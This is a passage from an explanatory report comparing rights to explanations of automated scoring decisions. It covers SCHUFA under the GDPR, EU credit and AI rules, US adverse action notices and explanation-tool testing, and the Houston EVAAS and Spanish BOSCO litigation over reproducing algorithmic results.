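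The wording of the GDPR partly supports the BGH, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions under Article 22. But the provision requires the information "at least in those cases", which a court could have read as permission to require it in other cases too.

How much the threshold harms people depends on the type of error. Anyone can ask SCHUFA for a copy of their data without having been refused anything, and that copy would show the loan applicant the falsely recorded missed payment before she applies for a loan. It would not show her that SCHUFA had put her in the wrong group or drawn a harsh conclusion from her address. To find that kind of error, she first has to apply and be turned down. The application itself can make things worse, because credit applications are among the data SCHUFA evaluates.

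The threshold matters much less for someone who already wants to contest a refusal, because she has the unfavourable decision that the presumption requires. On balance, the judgments probably leave her better off than she was in most German courts before October 2026, although the four claimants have to start again, three years after SCHUFA wrote to them.

### The 2026 score and the fear of gaming

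By the time the BGH ruled, SCHUFA was already replacing the disputed method. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score, which is the sum of the points a person receives on twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. The criteria include payment defaults, the age of the person's oldest credit card and how long she has lived at her current address.

A consumer who can see her points for each criterion can do much of what the Vienna expert wanted for CK. She can check the entries against her own records and add up the total. If her neighbour has held a credit card for just as long and received more points for it, the difference needs explaining. A single scale for everyone also makes it much harder for an agency to explain a score with an invented formula, because it cannot easily tell one customer that defaults do not count while deducting points for them from another.

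A customer who adds up her points still cannot tell why a long stay at one address earns as much as it does, or how often people with her total fail to repay. Hubrig calls the criteria only supposedly transparent and describes their introduction as a large publicity campaign. The changeover is also gradual, so a bank that still uses one of the older scores may refuse a customer whose new score looks excellent. The points she can see then do not explain the decision she wants to challenge.

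The new score helps test one of the most common objections to disclosure, which is that applicants who know how an agency calculates scores can improve theirs without becoming more likely to repay, making the scores less useful to lenders. For example, the refused loan applicant could get her loan by paying off her €12,000 of debt. If she borrows the €12,000 from her uncle, who does not report to any credit agency, the bank sees no debt and lends to her, but she owes as much as before.

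This is a real problem for some criteria, such as the age of a credit card, since a person can keep an old card open purely to earn points. It is much less of a problem for defaults. Nobody can undo a past default, and a customer who avoids the next one because she knows it would lower her score has become a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. Applicants also cannot simply make up much of this data, because banks and other companies report it.

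SCHUFA evidently considered the risk acceptable, since it chose to name the criteria and make the score a simple sum. It could choose criteria that are hard to manipulate, and an agency with a more complicated model might have more to lose from doing the same. A proper test would compare default rates among people with the same score before and after the change. Loans granted under the new score are less than nine months old, so it is too early to run that test.

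The gaming objection is weaker still against someone contesting a past decision, because nothing she learns can change the data the agency has already used. She could still use the knowledge in her next application, and a group of refused customers could pool their explanations to work out the formula. An agency with evidence that this would ruin its score could present it to the court, as it would a trade secret. A general fear of gaming should not be enough to withhold an explanation, particularly since the criteria easiest to game are often weak stand-ins for the ability to repay, and those are the ones an applicant has most reason to question.

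### What lenders and users of AI must say

Two newer EU laws require the organisation that deals with the customer to provide an explanation, whether or not an agency's score was decisive.

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Under Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This holds even if the assessment was only partly automated and the score was not decisive. She can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and its decision. A lender that rejects her must also tell her, where applicable, that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

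Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in that it covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and public benefits as well as credit scoring. It is narrower in that the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in consumer credit it may add little to the directive.

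| Rule | What triggers it | Who must explain | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, including a score on which a company draws strongly | Whoever made the automated decision, so for a decisive score the credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | How the lender assessed her, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
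| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful | The organisation using the system | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for the systems in Annex III, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, so nobody can invoke the right to an explanation. An applicant could reply that the list in Annex III already identifies the systems. A simple sum of points like SCHUFA's also may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, in which case Article 86 would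 not cover it.

Of the three, the directive is the easiest for a refused borrower to invoke, since she does not have to prove anything about the dealings between the bank and the agency. Its weakness is the gap the CJEU identified in 2023. A bank that buys a score may not know how the agency calculated it, and Article 18 does not expressly require the bank to find out. The bank can explain its threshold and what else it considered, but only the agency can explain the score. The loan applicant with the misfiled payment needs both explanations and may have to request them separately under two laws. The directive also covers only consumer credit, so it probably would not have helped CK with her phone contract.

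None of the three laws requires the organisation to prove that its explanation is true. They also do not require a lender to give a short list of specific reasons for a refusal, which US law has required for decades.

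## American credit refusals and the duty to state principal reasons

A lender in the United States that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, whether a loan officer, a table of points or a machine-learning model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law against lending discrimination, and Regulation B, its detailed rules, impose this duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes these rules and an official commentary on them. Unlike a SCHUFA customer, an American applicant does not have to show that a machine made the decision or that an agency's score was decisive.

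A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell an applicant the result. If it refuses, it must send her an "adverse action notice", a letter that either gives its reasons or tells her that she can ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it is not enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach its qualifying score.

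CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she moved too recently. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

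The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender uses information from outside sources. A lender that relies on a credit report must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, because it may have considered things that the score leaves out.

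*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) traces the rules to three aims: prohibiting discrimination, correcting errors in credit reports and teaching consumers to manage their finances. Congress put much weight on teaching. In 1976 it expected "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit" from telling people, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently (quoted in Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). A reason can serve this aim without serving the other two. An applicant who is given the reason "length of residence" learns that lenders like a settled address, but she cannot tell whether the lender has the wrong moving date or whether the factor mostly excludes people of one ethnic group.

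### One refusal, two sets of reasons

Suppose the refused loan applicant from the earlier example, whose file contains another customer's missed payment, applies to an American lender. This lender adds up points for four factors and lends to applicants who score at least 140. She scores 120. The table compares her points with the highest possible, the average for all applicants and the average for those who only just passed. The figures in brackets show how many points she falls short.

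| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 60 (25) | 55 (20) | 40 (5) |
| Share of card limits in use | 40 | 60 (20) | 45 (5) | 42 (2) |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 80 (50) | 40 (10) | 38 (8) |
| Time in current job | 15 | 50 (35) | 20 (5) | 22 (7) |
| Total | 120 | 250 (130) | 160 (40) | 142 (22) |

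The lender decides to state two reasons. If it ranks the factors by points lost against the maximum, it will tell her "age of oldest account" and "time in current job". If it ranks them by points lost against the average applicant, it will tell her "missed payments" and "age of oldest account". The false entry for missed payments lowers her score by 25 points, and without it she would have scored 145 and received the loan. Yet missed payments appear only in the second letter. Ranking against the maximum favours factors on which nearly everyone falls short, such as the age of the oldest account, for which even the average applicant gets only half of the 80 points.

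The commentary names two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either, but it does not name the maximum as a basis for comparison. A lender that prefers the first letter can use the second method and compare her with people who barely passed. They often have missed payments of their own, so hers hardly stands out, and the two largest shortfalls are again the account and the job. Unlike the comparison with all applicants, this method leaves out the false entry.

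Neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines "principal reason." The applicant could object that an entry must be one if it caused her denial, and common sense supports her. But Barocas and colleagues point out that neither official method uses the decision boundary as its point of comparison. The second comes close by comparing her with people just above the boundary, but it measures how far her points differ from theirs, not whether changing a single factor would have changed the result.

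The applicant's credit report may help, because the missed payment would appear there whichever method the lender used, and she can dispute it. But if the lender took the entry from its own records, the FCRA does not give her a report to check, and the two reasons in the letter may be all she has. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

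To detect the lender's choice, she would need much more information than the letter has to contain. From her points for each factor, the pass mark and the points available for a clean payment record, she could see that she was 20 points short and that the missed payment lost her more than 20 points. With the averages for both comparison groups, she could redo the ranking and see that the other official method would have named the missed payment. The lender would also have to explain why it gave only two reasons, since the third would have been "missed payments" under either of the rankings that left it out of the top two. A regulator or an auditor would have to check the averages.

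Barocas and colleagues ask for less. They want the law to require lenders, as an absolute minimum, to disclose the method they use to generate explanations. In this example, disclosing that the lender had compared the applicant with people who just passed would alert an expert to look for the alternative, but it would not show the applicant what the alternative was. Lenders with more complicated models make a similar choice when they select the reference data for SHAP.

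### What a short list takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues group principal reasons with counterfactual explanations because both pick out a few factors and withhold the rest. They argue that such explanations depend on assumptions that lenders rarely justify, including that a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told that her income is too low may find a better-paid job, only to lose points because she has just started it. If the refusal letter did not mention time in the job, she had no reason to expect this.

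A lender also has to assume a scale for comparing shortfalls. It must convert income, years in a job and missed payments to a common measure, which it usually takes from its own data. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations, and neither figure has to match what a year or $5,000 is worth to her. This step is easy to miss in a scorecard because the points already look comparable.

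The explanations also assume that nothing else in the applicant's life depends on the same factors. She may want to change jobs for better health insurance, even if staying would help her get credit. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same over time, that changing a factor in one direction always helps, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. But a model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job above those who have spent less or more, and an applicant refused for "length of employment" would not know whether hers was too short or too long. And when loans are offered at different interest rates, a lender can choose to explain how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most.

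Much of this argument concerns recourse, and part of it does not apply to an applicant who wants to overturn a past refusal. It does not matter to her that the model may change next year or that following the advice would mean giving up a better job. The problems of scale and direction do matter, because she cannot challenge a factor without knowing which way it counted and how much. The lender's freedom to choose which reasons to give also matters. Barocas and colleagues describe it as a new power that the lender gains from explanations meant to restrain it.

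They also see an advantage of principal reasons over counterfactuals in a dispute. A counterfactual about something easy to change may hide a fixed characteristic that decided the case, leaving the applicant to believe that she controlled the outcome. A list of principal reasons should name what counted most against her, even if she can never change it.

Blattner and colleagues describe how lenders translate a model's output into "reason codes", short standard phrases often taken from the sample form in Regulation B. These phrases reduce doubt about whether a letter complies and reveal little to competitors. They are also probably easier to understand than the names of a model's inputs. For example, a machine-learning model may treat mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, but an applicant gains little from seeing three reasons where "mortgage delinquency"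 would do. However, Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B* says that the consultancy generally tells its clients to disclose every reason, so that applicants know what to fix.

This reply is convincing for a person who wants to qualify next year, and a letter with 300 factors would help nobody. But it is a claim about readability, so its supporters should test it by asking applicants what they understood. It also does not explain why a lender should withhold the points and the comparison group from a refused applicant who asks for them. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that enough additional detail would let someone reconstruct the model. That risk is a stronger objection to letting everyone try unlimited variations than to showing one person the calculation behind her own refusal.

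### Complex models and the tests of 2023

With a scorecard, the lender can see how many points the applicant lost on each factor, but with a complex machine-learning model, it may not know its own principal reasons. The CFPB addressed this problem on 26 May 2022 in Circular 2022-03, which set out its reading of existing law. WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* summarises the CFPB's position that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons even if they use "black-box" models. The CFPB accepted that some lenders use a separate method to approximate what their model does. It reminded them that they must validate the approximation's accuracy but did not explain how to do so.

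Under Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, a lender could not simply tick the closest reason on the official sample form if that reason did not accurately and specifically state why it had refused credit. For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

Blattner and colleagues tested whether the available tools could find accurate reasons, in a study run by FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, with researchers from Stanford. They built four credit models from American credit bureau data for 2009 to 2017, ranging from a conventional statistical model to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They then sampled 3,000 credit card applicants for whom one of the models predicted more than a 10% chance of default, and counted them as refused. Five technology companies named the four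 inputs they judged to have contributed most to each refusal. The researchers did the same with four open-source versions of LIME and SHAP.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers judged the answers indirectly. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model would have accepted that applicant, something other than those inputs must have mattered. Second, they improved the four inputs and compared the fall in predicted default risk with the effect of changing four random inputs, or four closely correlated with the named ones.

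Four of the nine tools, three from companies and one open-source, did well on both simple and complex models. All four ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk, according to SHAP. The other five did poorly on complex models. They used LIME or ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values in either direction, which can list something that counted strongly in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. Some tools did no better than a random choice of inputs.

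Even when the best tools chose the four inputs to name, improving those inputs often did not reverse the refusal. A model with hundreds of inputs gives each little weight, so four can account for only part of a decision. The good tools also named somewhat different inputs for the same person, although most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. A lender that uses only respectable tools therefore still has some choice about what to tell the applicant.

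The study has gaps that matter in a dispute. The credit bureau had masked the names of many inputs, so nobody could test the step from inputs to the phrases that applicants read. The companies also had every reason to do well, and none was trying to hide anything. But the first test could catch a lender that was hiding something. A regulator could take the letter that cited the age of the applicant's oldest account and her time in the job, and look for people with the same points on both. Someone who also had average points for the other two factors would score 145 and get the loan, so the letter must have left out something important. A letter that cited missed payments and the age of the account would pass the test, because a person who matched her on those two factors and was average otherwise would score 130 and also be refused.

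The tools have had more than three years to improve since then. Zest AI, one of the companies that took part in the study, writes in *Model Explainability* (2025) that it has empirically validated the accuracy of the key factors its SHAP-type methods identify. Zest AI sells these methods to lenders, so a bank or regulator should want to see the same test done by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

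### Earnest and the missing reasons

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, on 12 May 2025. The agency's head, Russell Vought, called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but told the Bureau not to enforce or rely on the documents during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The circulars had interpreted the law without adding to it, so lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons. But no federal agency now tells them that using a complicated model doesn't excuse them from this duty, or that they must check the tool that generates their reasons.

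States can act on their own. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which uses algorithmic models to decide on student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and no court ruled on them.

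Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017 it included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. According to the Attorney General, this variable affected both approvals and loan terms, and it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

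The Attorney General also examined the letters. Employees who declined an application by hand picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, such as the Cohort Default Rate, the rank of the school and the type of degree. When the right reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had declined the application, without knowing how it had reached that decision.

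An applicant who was refused because of her college could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason. An investigator with only the model might have found the racial disparity but would not have known that the letters could conceal its cause. The Attorney General could compare the menu of reasons with the list of variables, which made the gaps in the menu visible. This required the power to demand both documents, but no advanced explanation method.

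In the settlement, Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank, and to adopt methods that ensure its credit models are interpretable and let it validate each reason in every letter. For every application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction, and the Attorney General can request the underlying data. The requirement to validate every letter is stricter than Circular 2022-03, which addressed the accuracy of the method. A method that is accurate for most applicants can still produce a wrong letter for one of them.

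The settlement binds only Earnest, and its applicants cannot see the records. Even with validation, a lender can still choose between the two letters in the scorecard example. Both letters are accurate, because the applicant lost points on every factor they name. To prevent a lender from choosing the more convenient letter, a regulator would have to fix the comparison group in advance, or at least require the lender to use the same one for every applicant and disclose it.

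### Regulation B at the end of 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. According to the CFPB's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the final rule makes three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to state reasons. The most important here removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most of them opposed the rule.

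A refused applicant still has the same right to reasons, but she has fewer legal grounds for challenging them. Before July, an applicant whose letter named the college she attended could have argued under Regulation B that this factor excludes Black applicants and has no legitimate business justification. Now she would have to persuade a court that ECOA itself still covers such a claim, show that the lender discriminated intentionally, or find a state law that helps her. Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection act against Earnest, but part of its case about the Cohort Default Rate was based on ECOA and would be harder to bring today.

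The change may not last. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their challenge to all three changes. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Federal supervisors still have some interest in the models. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and the agency that supervises national banks is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

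Colorado will require banks to disclose more about a refusal than federal law does. From 1 January 2027, they must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has just adopted implementing rules, which cover loan servicing and debt collection among other financial services, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

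If the lender in the scorecard example counted as using AI, this duty would help the applicant more than a better ranking of reasons would. She would see the missed payment whichever comparison group the lender chose, even if the entry came from the lender's own records. The duty would help her much less if the data were correct but the lender had given them an indefensible weight.

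## Houston teachers and a Spanish energy subsidy where challengers asked to recompute the result

A borrower who knows the lender's reasons and can see her data still has to trust the lender's account of how the data led to the refusal, unless she can repeat the calculation herself. Teachers in Houston argued in court that their school district could not dismiss them over scores they had no way to recalculate. In Spain, a foundation sued for the source code of a program used to refuse people a discount on their electricity bills. The teachers and the foundation each already had a description of the method but considered it inadequate.

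### A score that could cost a teacher her job

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began to rate teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. It used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorts teachers into five bands.

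The lowest band, "well below", covers scores below −2. If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average, a standard error of 1.49 would give her −2.01 and put her in that band, while a standard error of 1.51 would give her −1.99 and put her in the band above. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such results.

The difference could matter a lot to the teacher. Student performance made up half of the overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly by progress towards this goal. The share of ineffective teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 25% a year over three school years, still far short of the goal.

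The president of the Houston Federation of Teachers, the local union, identified 12 members who had lost their continuing contracts over low scores. The district could end such contracts only for good cause. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings, so no hearing officer examined their scores.

### Why a teacher could not check her own score

SAS treated its source code and the details of its method as trade secrets and did not show them even to the school district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. It gave teachers a general description of EVAAS, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching they were responsible for. A teacher could use the list to spot a student she had never taught, but she could not tell whether SAS had used the right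 test results or calculated her score correctly.

Even a complete file on her own students would not have been enough to check her score, because it also depended on other teachers' results. Suppose there are only three classes, whose results improve by 4, 6 and 11 points. The average is 7, so the first teacher is 3 points below it. If the 11 was a typing error for 8, the correct average is 6 and she is 2 points below it. She could not have found that mistake in her own records. EVAAS used many more students and a more complicated calculation, so one typing error would normally have had a much smaller effect, but even a very small change could move a teacher into a different band.

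The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher did. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score on its own. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. A teacher who proved a mistake might therefore still have had to keep the score.

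### What the Houston court decided

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a teacher's contract can count as property. Federal courts covering Texas require that a teacher facing dismissal be told the reason in enough detail "to show any error that may exist". The district asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. On 4 May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith denied it for the procedural claim because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

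Judge Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew how the laboratory worked and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that due process required a chance to run their own test. Judge Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are an accepted way to detect a substance, while experts still disagreed about how to measure good teaching.

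The district replied that nobody needs to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. The judge pointed out that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The district also called the score just one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore the score, given the district's goal of removing 85% of teachers with ineffective ratings.

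The judge agreed that the teachers could not force SAS to give up its business, but said that SAS's trade secrets did not entitle a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency bases such serious decisions on an algorithm too secret to satisfy due process, he wrote, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the secrets alone. This gives an opposing party a way to win without seeing the code. It also puts pressure on the agency, which can demand a checkable score when it chooses a vendor.

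The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that EVAAS was so biased and unstable that using it was irrational, but the Constitution lets a government use a "blunt tool" as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. One of their own experts had accepted that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge also rejected the argument that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with EVAAS, in violation of equal protection, but the judge did not see this as the kind of unequal classification that such a claim requires.

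The procedural claim never reached trial because the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). American School & University reported the main result under the title *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

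The ruling is a weaker precedent than the outcome might suggest, because a trial court issued it before trial and no appeals court reviewed it. It also depends on a constitutional rule that binds only public bodies, so the rule would not stop a private bank from using a score that nobody can reproduce.

### How Civio came to ask for BOSCO's code

Spain gives people at risk of energy poverty a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since November 2017, government software called BOSCO has checked who qualifies. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO compares them with official records, including tax and social security data. It then shows whether the applicant qualifies, and the company must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reason when an applicant is rejected.

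Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spain's public institutions, heard from people who believed they had been entitled to the discount. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) describes one person whose application BOSCO automatically discarded, and explains that Civio wanted the source code to confirm such accounts and look for other faults. In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the code then in use, the technical specification, the test results and any other documents showing how it worked.

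The ministry did not answer in time. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council, which handles freedom of information complaints, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a "functional analysis" of what the program does and test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicants. Civio publicly reported significant errors that same year, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In court, Civio gave two examples: BOSCO refused widows the discount and required large families to give a consent that the regulation did not mention.

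A reader can find errors in the design by comparing the functional analysis with the regulation, but the analysis is much less useful for finding places where the programmers did not follow the design. The regulation lets people qualify either through a low income or by belonging to a listed group, such as pensioners on the minimum pension. If the program checked only whether applicants belonged to a listed group, it would refuse people who qualify only through a low income, even though the functional analysis correctly listed both routes. The test cases would reveal the fault only if one of them described such a person.

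Two courts nevertheless found the documents sufficient or the code too sensitive to release. The first, in December 2021, thought the documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. It added that when BOSCO could not complete a check, this was not a refusal because the applicant only had to send in more paperwork. But the ministerial order on the procedure requires the electricity company to reject the application in that situation and pass on the reason.

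### The state's arguments and the Supreme Court's answer

The state argued that BOSCO was its intellectual property and that others could copy the program if they had the code. It also relied on a report by the official whose department ran the system. The official warned that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach sensitive records, such as whether an applicant had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence. They might also break into other databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the second court accepted these warnings.

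Third, the state argued that a refused applicant does not need the code. The conditions for the discount are in published law, so in the state's view she only has to prove that she meets them, not that the program malfunctioned. This is a good point about an individual complaint, and an applicant with her tax return and family documents may well win without seeing any code. But BOSCO does not show which condition she supposedly failed, so she may not know what to prove. Winning would also correct only her own refusal, and the program would continue to refuse everyone else with the same problem.

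On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). It accepted that copyright protects the code, but gave this little weight because copyright mainly rewards creators for their work and investment, whereas the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing with anyone. The court added that conditions on access could easily reduce the risk of unauthorised use.

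The judges also accepted the factual finding that releasing source code can make a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But this is true of any program, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could obtain source code under the transparency law. The lower court had not weighed the risk against the public interest. The code contained no applicants' data, and the state had not described the danger specifically enough. Independent scrutiny could also help find weaknesses early. The court cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example of a government program with public code.

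The Tribunal Supremo then held that a functional explanation was not enough, because without the code nobody could check "with accuracy and detail" whether the program's instructions followed the law. The judges gave particular weight to the fact that BOSCO decides on a social benefit without giving reasons, and that an automated error repeats itself. They also noted that no independent authority was checking such programs.

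Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That describes the general principle fairly, but the court was more cautious about source code. It said transparency may "on occasion" require access to the code, and based its order on the circumstances of this case. A city whose program gives full reasons for every refusal could argue that its residents do not need the code.

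As a fallback, Civio also requested only the part of the code that makes the decision. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argues that authorities must release a partial version whenever they can remove the sensitive parts. The court did not need to decide on the fallback request because it ordered access to all of the code.

Civio won, but it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after requesting it, according to its *Management Report 2025*. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed the code over since. Civio has published the functional analysis and the test cases, so anyone can compare those with the regulation.

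### What it takes to repeat a calculation

To repeat a result, an opposing party needs the code, the parameters (the numbers the code uses in its calculation), the input data, and the right version of each. What this involves depends on the system. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote. A typical machine-learning model for credit or recruitment learns its parameters from past cases, then applies them to one person at a time. A teacher's EVAAS score is harder to repeat because it is itself a parameter that SAS estimates from everyone's data.

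| What is needed | Rule-based program such as BOSCO | Trained model that scores one person | EVAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The conditions and the order in which the program checks them | The steps that prepare the data, run the model and turn its output into a decision | The equations, software and decision rules |
| Parameters | Income limits and other values, mostly set by law | The learned weights, possibly millions of them, and the pass mark | Estimated again whenever SAS runs the analysis |
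| Input data | The applicant's details and what the official databases returned | Every input in the form in which the model received it | Test results of the teacher's students and of all those in the comparison |
| Version and date | The code, limits and records in use on the day of the refusal | The exact trained model in use that day | The software and test data used for that year's scores |

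The code alone is most informative for a program like BOSCO. A programmer can find a missing condition by comparing the code with the regulation, without any applicant's data. But a bank and a hospital may run their neural networks with almost the same code, because the models differ almost entirely in their weights. Reading the weights would reveal little, so an expert has to run the model on chosen inputs.

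An expert who has the finished model does not need its training data to repeat a past decision, but she does need that data if the dispute is about how the model came to treat people as it does. Retraining on the same data may produce slightly different weights, because training often involves random choices, so a bank that has not kept the model it used on the day of a refusal probably cannot recreate it exactly.

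Although BOSCO is a simple program, someone it refused in 2018 needs the 2018 version and the tax record it found at the time, because the error that led to the refusal may since have been fixed. The current version is still useful to Civio, which wants to know whether the program follows the law. An organisation that expects challenges should therefore save the inputs and version number when it makes each decision, since this takes little effort then and may be impossible later.

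### A correct calculation can still be wrong

Suppose the bank gives the refused loan applicant from the earlier example its formula and its file on her. She gets 43 points, as the bank did, but the refusal is still wrong because the missed payment in her file is another customer's. She can't learn this from the formula. Once she has spotted the false entry, though, she can rerun the calculation without it to prove that it caused the refusal. That is more useful to her than reproducing the original score.

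Now suppose the missed payment really is hers, but she missed it because the bank's payment system was down. The formula deducts 15 points whatever the reason, so she will get 43 every time she repeats the calculation. Her complaint is that the rule is unfair. To support it, she needs an argument about what a missed payment should count for, or evidence that people in her situation repay their loans.

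In a footnote, the Houston judge distinguished whether a score was accurate from whether it measured good teaching. He called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it by its own method, with the right data and properly working software. Education Week reported that critics said teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students risked lower scores. A teacher in either group might have reproduced her score to the second decimal place and still had good reason to think it unfair.

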